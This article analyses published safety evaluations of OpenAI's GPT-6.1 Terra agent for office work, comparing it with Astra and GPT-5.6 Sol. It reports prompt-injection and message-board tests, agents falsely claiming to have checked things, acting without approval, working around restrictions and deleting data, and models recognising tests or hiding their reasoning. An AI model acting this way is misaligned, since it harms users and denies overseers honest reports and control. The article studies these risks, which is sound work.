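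In the version of the test that OpenAI describes for Astra, an agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach a simulated message board, where posts encourage it to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke failures. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. An agent doing office work would rarely encounter a situation like this.

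With 80 runs, Terra's true failure rate on this test could be from about 8% to 23%. GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.25% would be a single failure in 80 runs, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 11 failures to 1. Terra therefore seems easier to mislead in this way than the more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs on the September version.

The message board is also the closest available evidence on how well Terra resists prompt injection, in which someone places malicious instructions in content the agent will read. For example, an agent entering invoices reads documents from outside the company, and one of them could contain an instruction to approve a payment. The addendum has a section on prompt injection, but Lee doesn't report Terra's score.

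Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that it had selected from its own contests, in coding, tool use and computer use. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success:

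1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.085, so p ≈ 0.6%

A small risk per attempt adds up when an attacker can keep sending invoices. A company also can't assume that Terra is as resistant as Astra, which followed none of the message board's unauthorised instructions.

### Honesty about the work

If an agent skips ten unreadable invoices and reports that it entered them all, nobody may notice until a supplier complains. OpenAI tests for this kind of dishonesty in two ways. One test uses programming tasks selected to elicit false reports from a model, such as a claim that it checked something it hadn't. The other gives the model a question that would normally require a search, disables the search tool and records whether the final answer states that the tool was unavailable.

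At max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made false reports four times as often as Astra in the first test and failed ten times as often in the second. The Terra addendum also has a section on deception, but Lee's article gives no rates from it, so readers can learn little from the published accounts about how honest Terra is about its own work.

*OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues* (Kitson, 2026) reports that such dishonesty was one reason OpenAI held back Astra, which occasionally misled users about what it was doing or acted without prior approval. OpenAI released Terra four weeks later, so it presumably considered Terra's remaining failures less serious.

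### Why Terra can improve and still fail

OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra stays within a task's scope more often than GPT-5.6 Terra. That can be true even if the new model works around 29.6% of warnings, because the old one may have worked around more. Lee gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Terra on that test, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the same generation, worked around 64%.

Wheatley suggests that Terra's better abilities came with a slight loss of safety, and Lee concludes that the cheaper, faster model was also more persistent in finishing its tasks. Both interpretations fit the comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol, but neither follows from comparing Terra with its predecessor, which is the comparison that matters to a customer deciding whether to upgrade.

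The most relevant baseline for computer use is a test OpenAI ran on the GPT-5.6 models and Astra. The agent works in realistic email, messaging, sales and project management applications. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions make mistakes easy, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, instructions that tell the agent when to pause for the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

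| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Terra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Terra, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 13.5% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 24.6% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 9.6% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 10.6% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| Getting around a restriction | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Terra's overall rate by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. With the policy on, Astra's advantage in transactions and data leaks almost disappeared, so for those risks the instructions mattered more than the choice between these two models. A result for GPT-6.1 Terra below 5.7% under the same conditions would directly support OpenAI's claim, but Lee doesn't report one.

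Failure rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol got around a restriction in 0.4% of cases without the policy, compared with 64% in the warnings test, where every run began at a barrier.

The simulated Codex work is closer to normal use. OpenAI took past tasks from its employees, removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model redo it. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with level 3 covering actions such as deleting cloud data without approval.

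Terra received 22 flags at level 3 or above in 48,690 tasks, or about one in 2,200. Lee says the previous model received more. Astra received 34 in 54,218 tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. These were programming tasks inside OpenAI, so the rate may not apply to an accounting department. Milder problems, such as overstating confidence or success, were much more common, at least for Astra, which received level 1 or 2 flags on 13.62% of tasks.

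### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Lee reports signs of such recognition in 9.88% of cases for Terra and 4.35% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These are probably shares of the simulated Codex tasks, because OpenAI measured recognition there for Astra and found a similar rate, 9.6%. The measure relies on the model's written reasoning. The rate was 0.76% in the original, real conversations, so the simulation seems to have made models more likely to think they were being tested.

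If the 9.88% does refer to the Codex tasks, a simple calculation shows how much this recognition could have hidden. Suppose Terra behaved well in every task it recognised as a test, and only for that reason. All 22 serious flags would then come from the remaining 90.12% of tasks:

22 ÷ (48,690 × 0.9012) ≈ 0.050%

The rate would rise only from 0.045% to 0.050%. It could rise further if Terra was most suspicious of the tasks that offered the most temptation. OpenAI checked this effect for Astra by leaving out the tasks in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of recognition. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

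Models recognising that they're being tested may be a bigger problem in tests designed to provoke failure, because the scenarios are more artificial. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at max effort. Given that rate and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment. Terra's reasoning could mention being evaluated about as often on the warnings test. If so, Terra might work around more than 29.6% of comparable barriers in real work.

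Testing could also overstate how careless Terra is. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it thinks nothing in the environment is real. This could explain some of Terra's failures on the message board, and Terra might be more careful with a real customer's data.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol can, and can do more without writing any reasoning. If Terra shares these traits, 9.88% is a minimum for how often it recognizes a test. A company can avoid part of the problem by giving Terra narrow permissions on real but reversible work, then checking the activity logs for what it does each time the software refuses a request.
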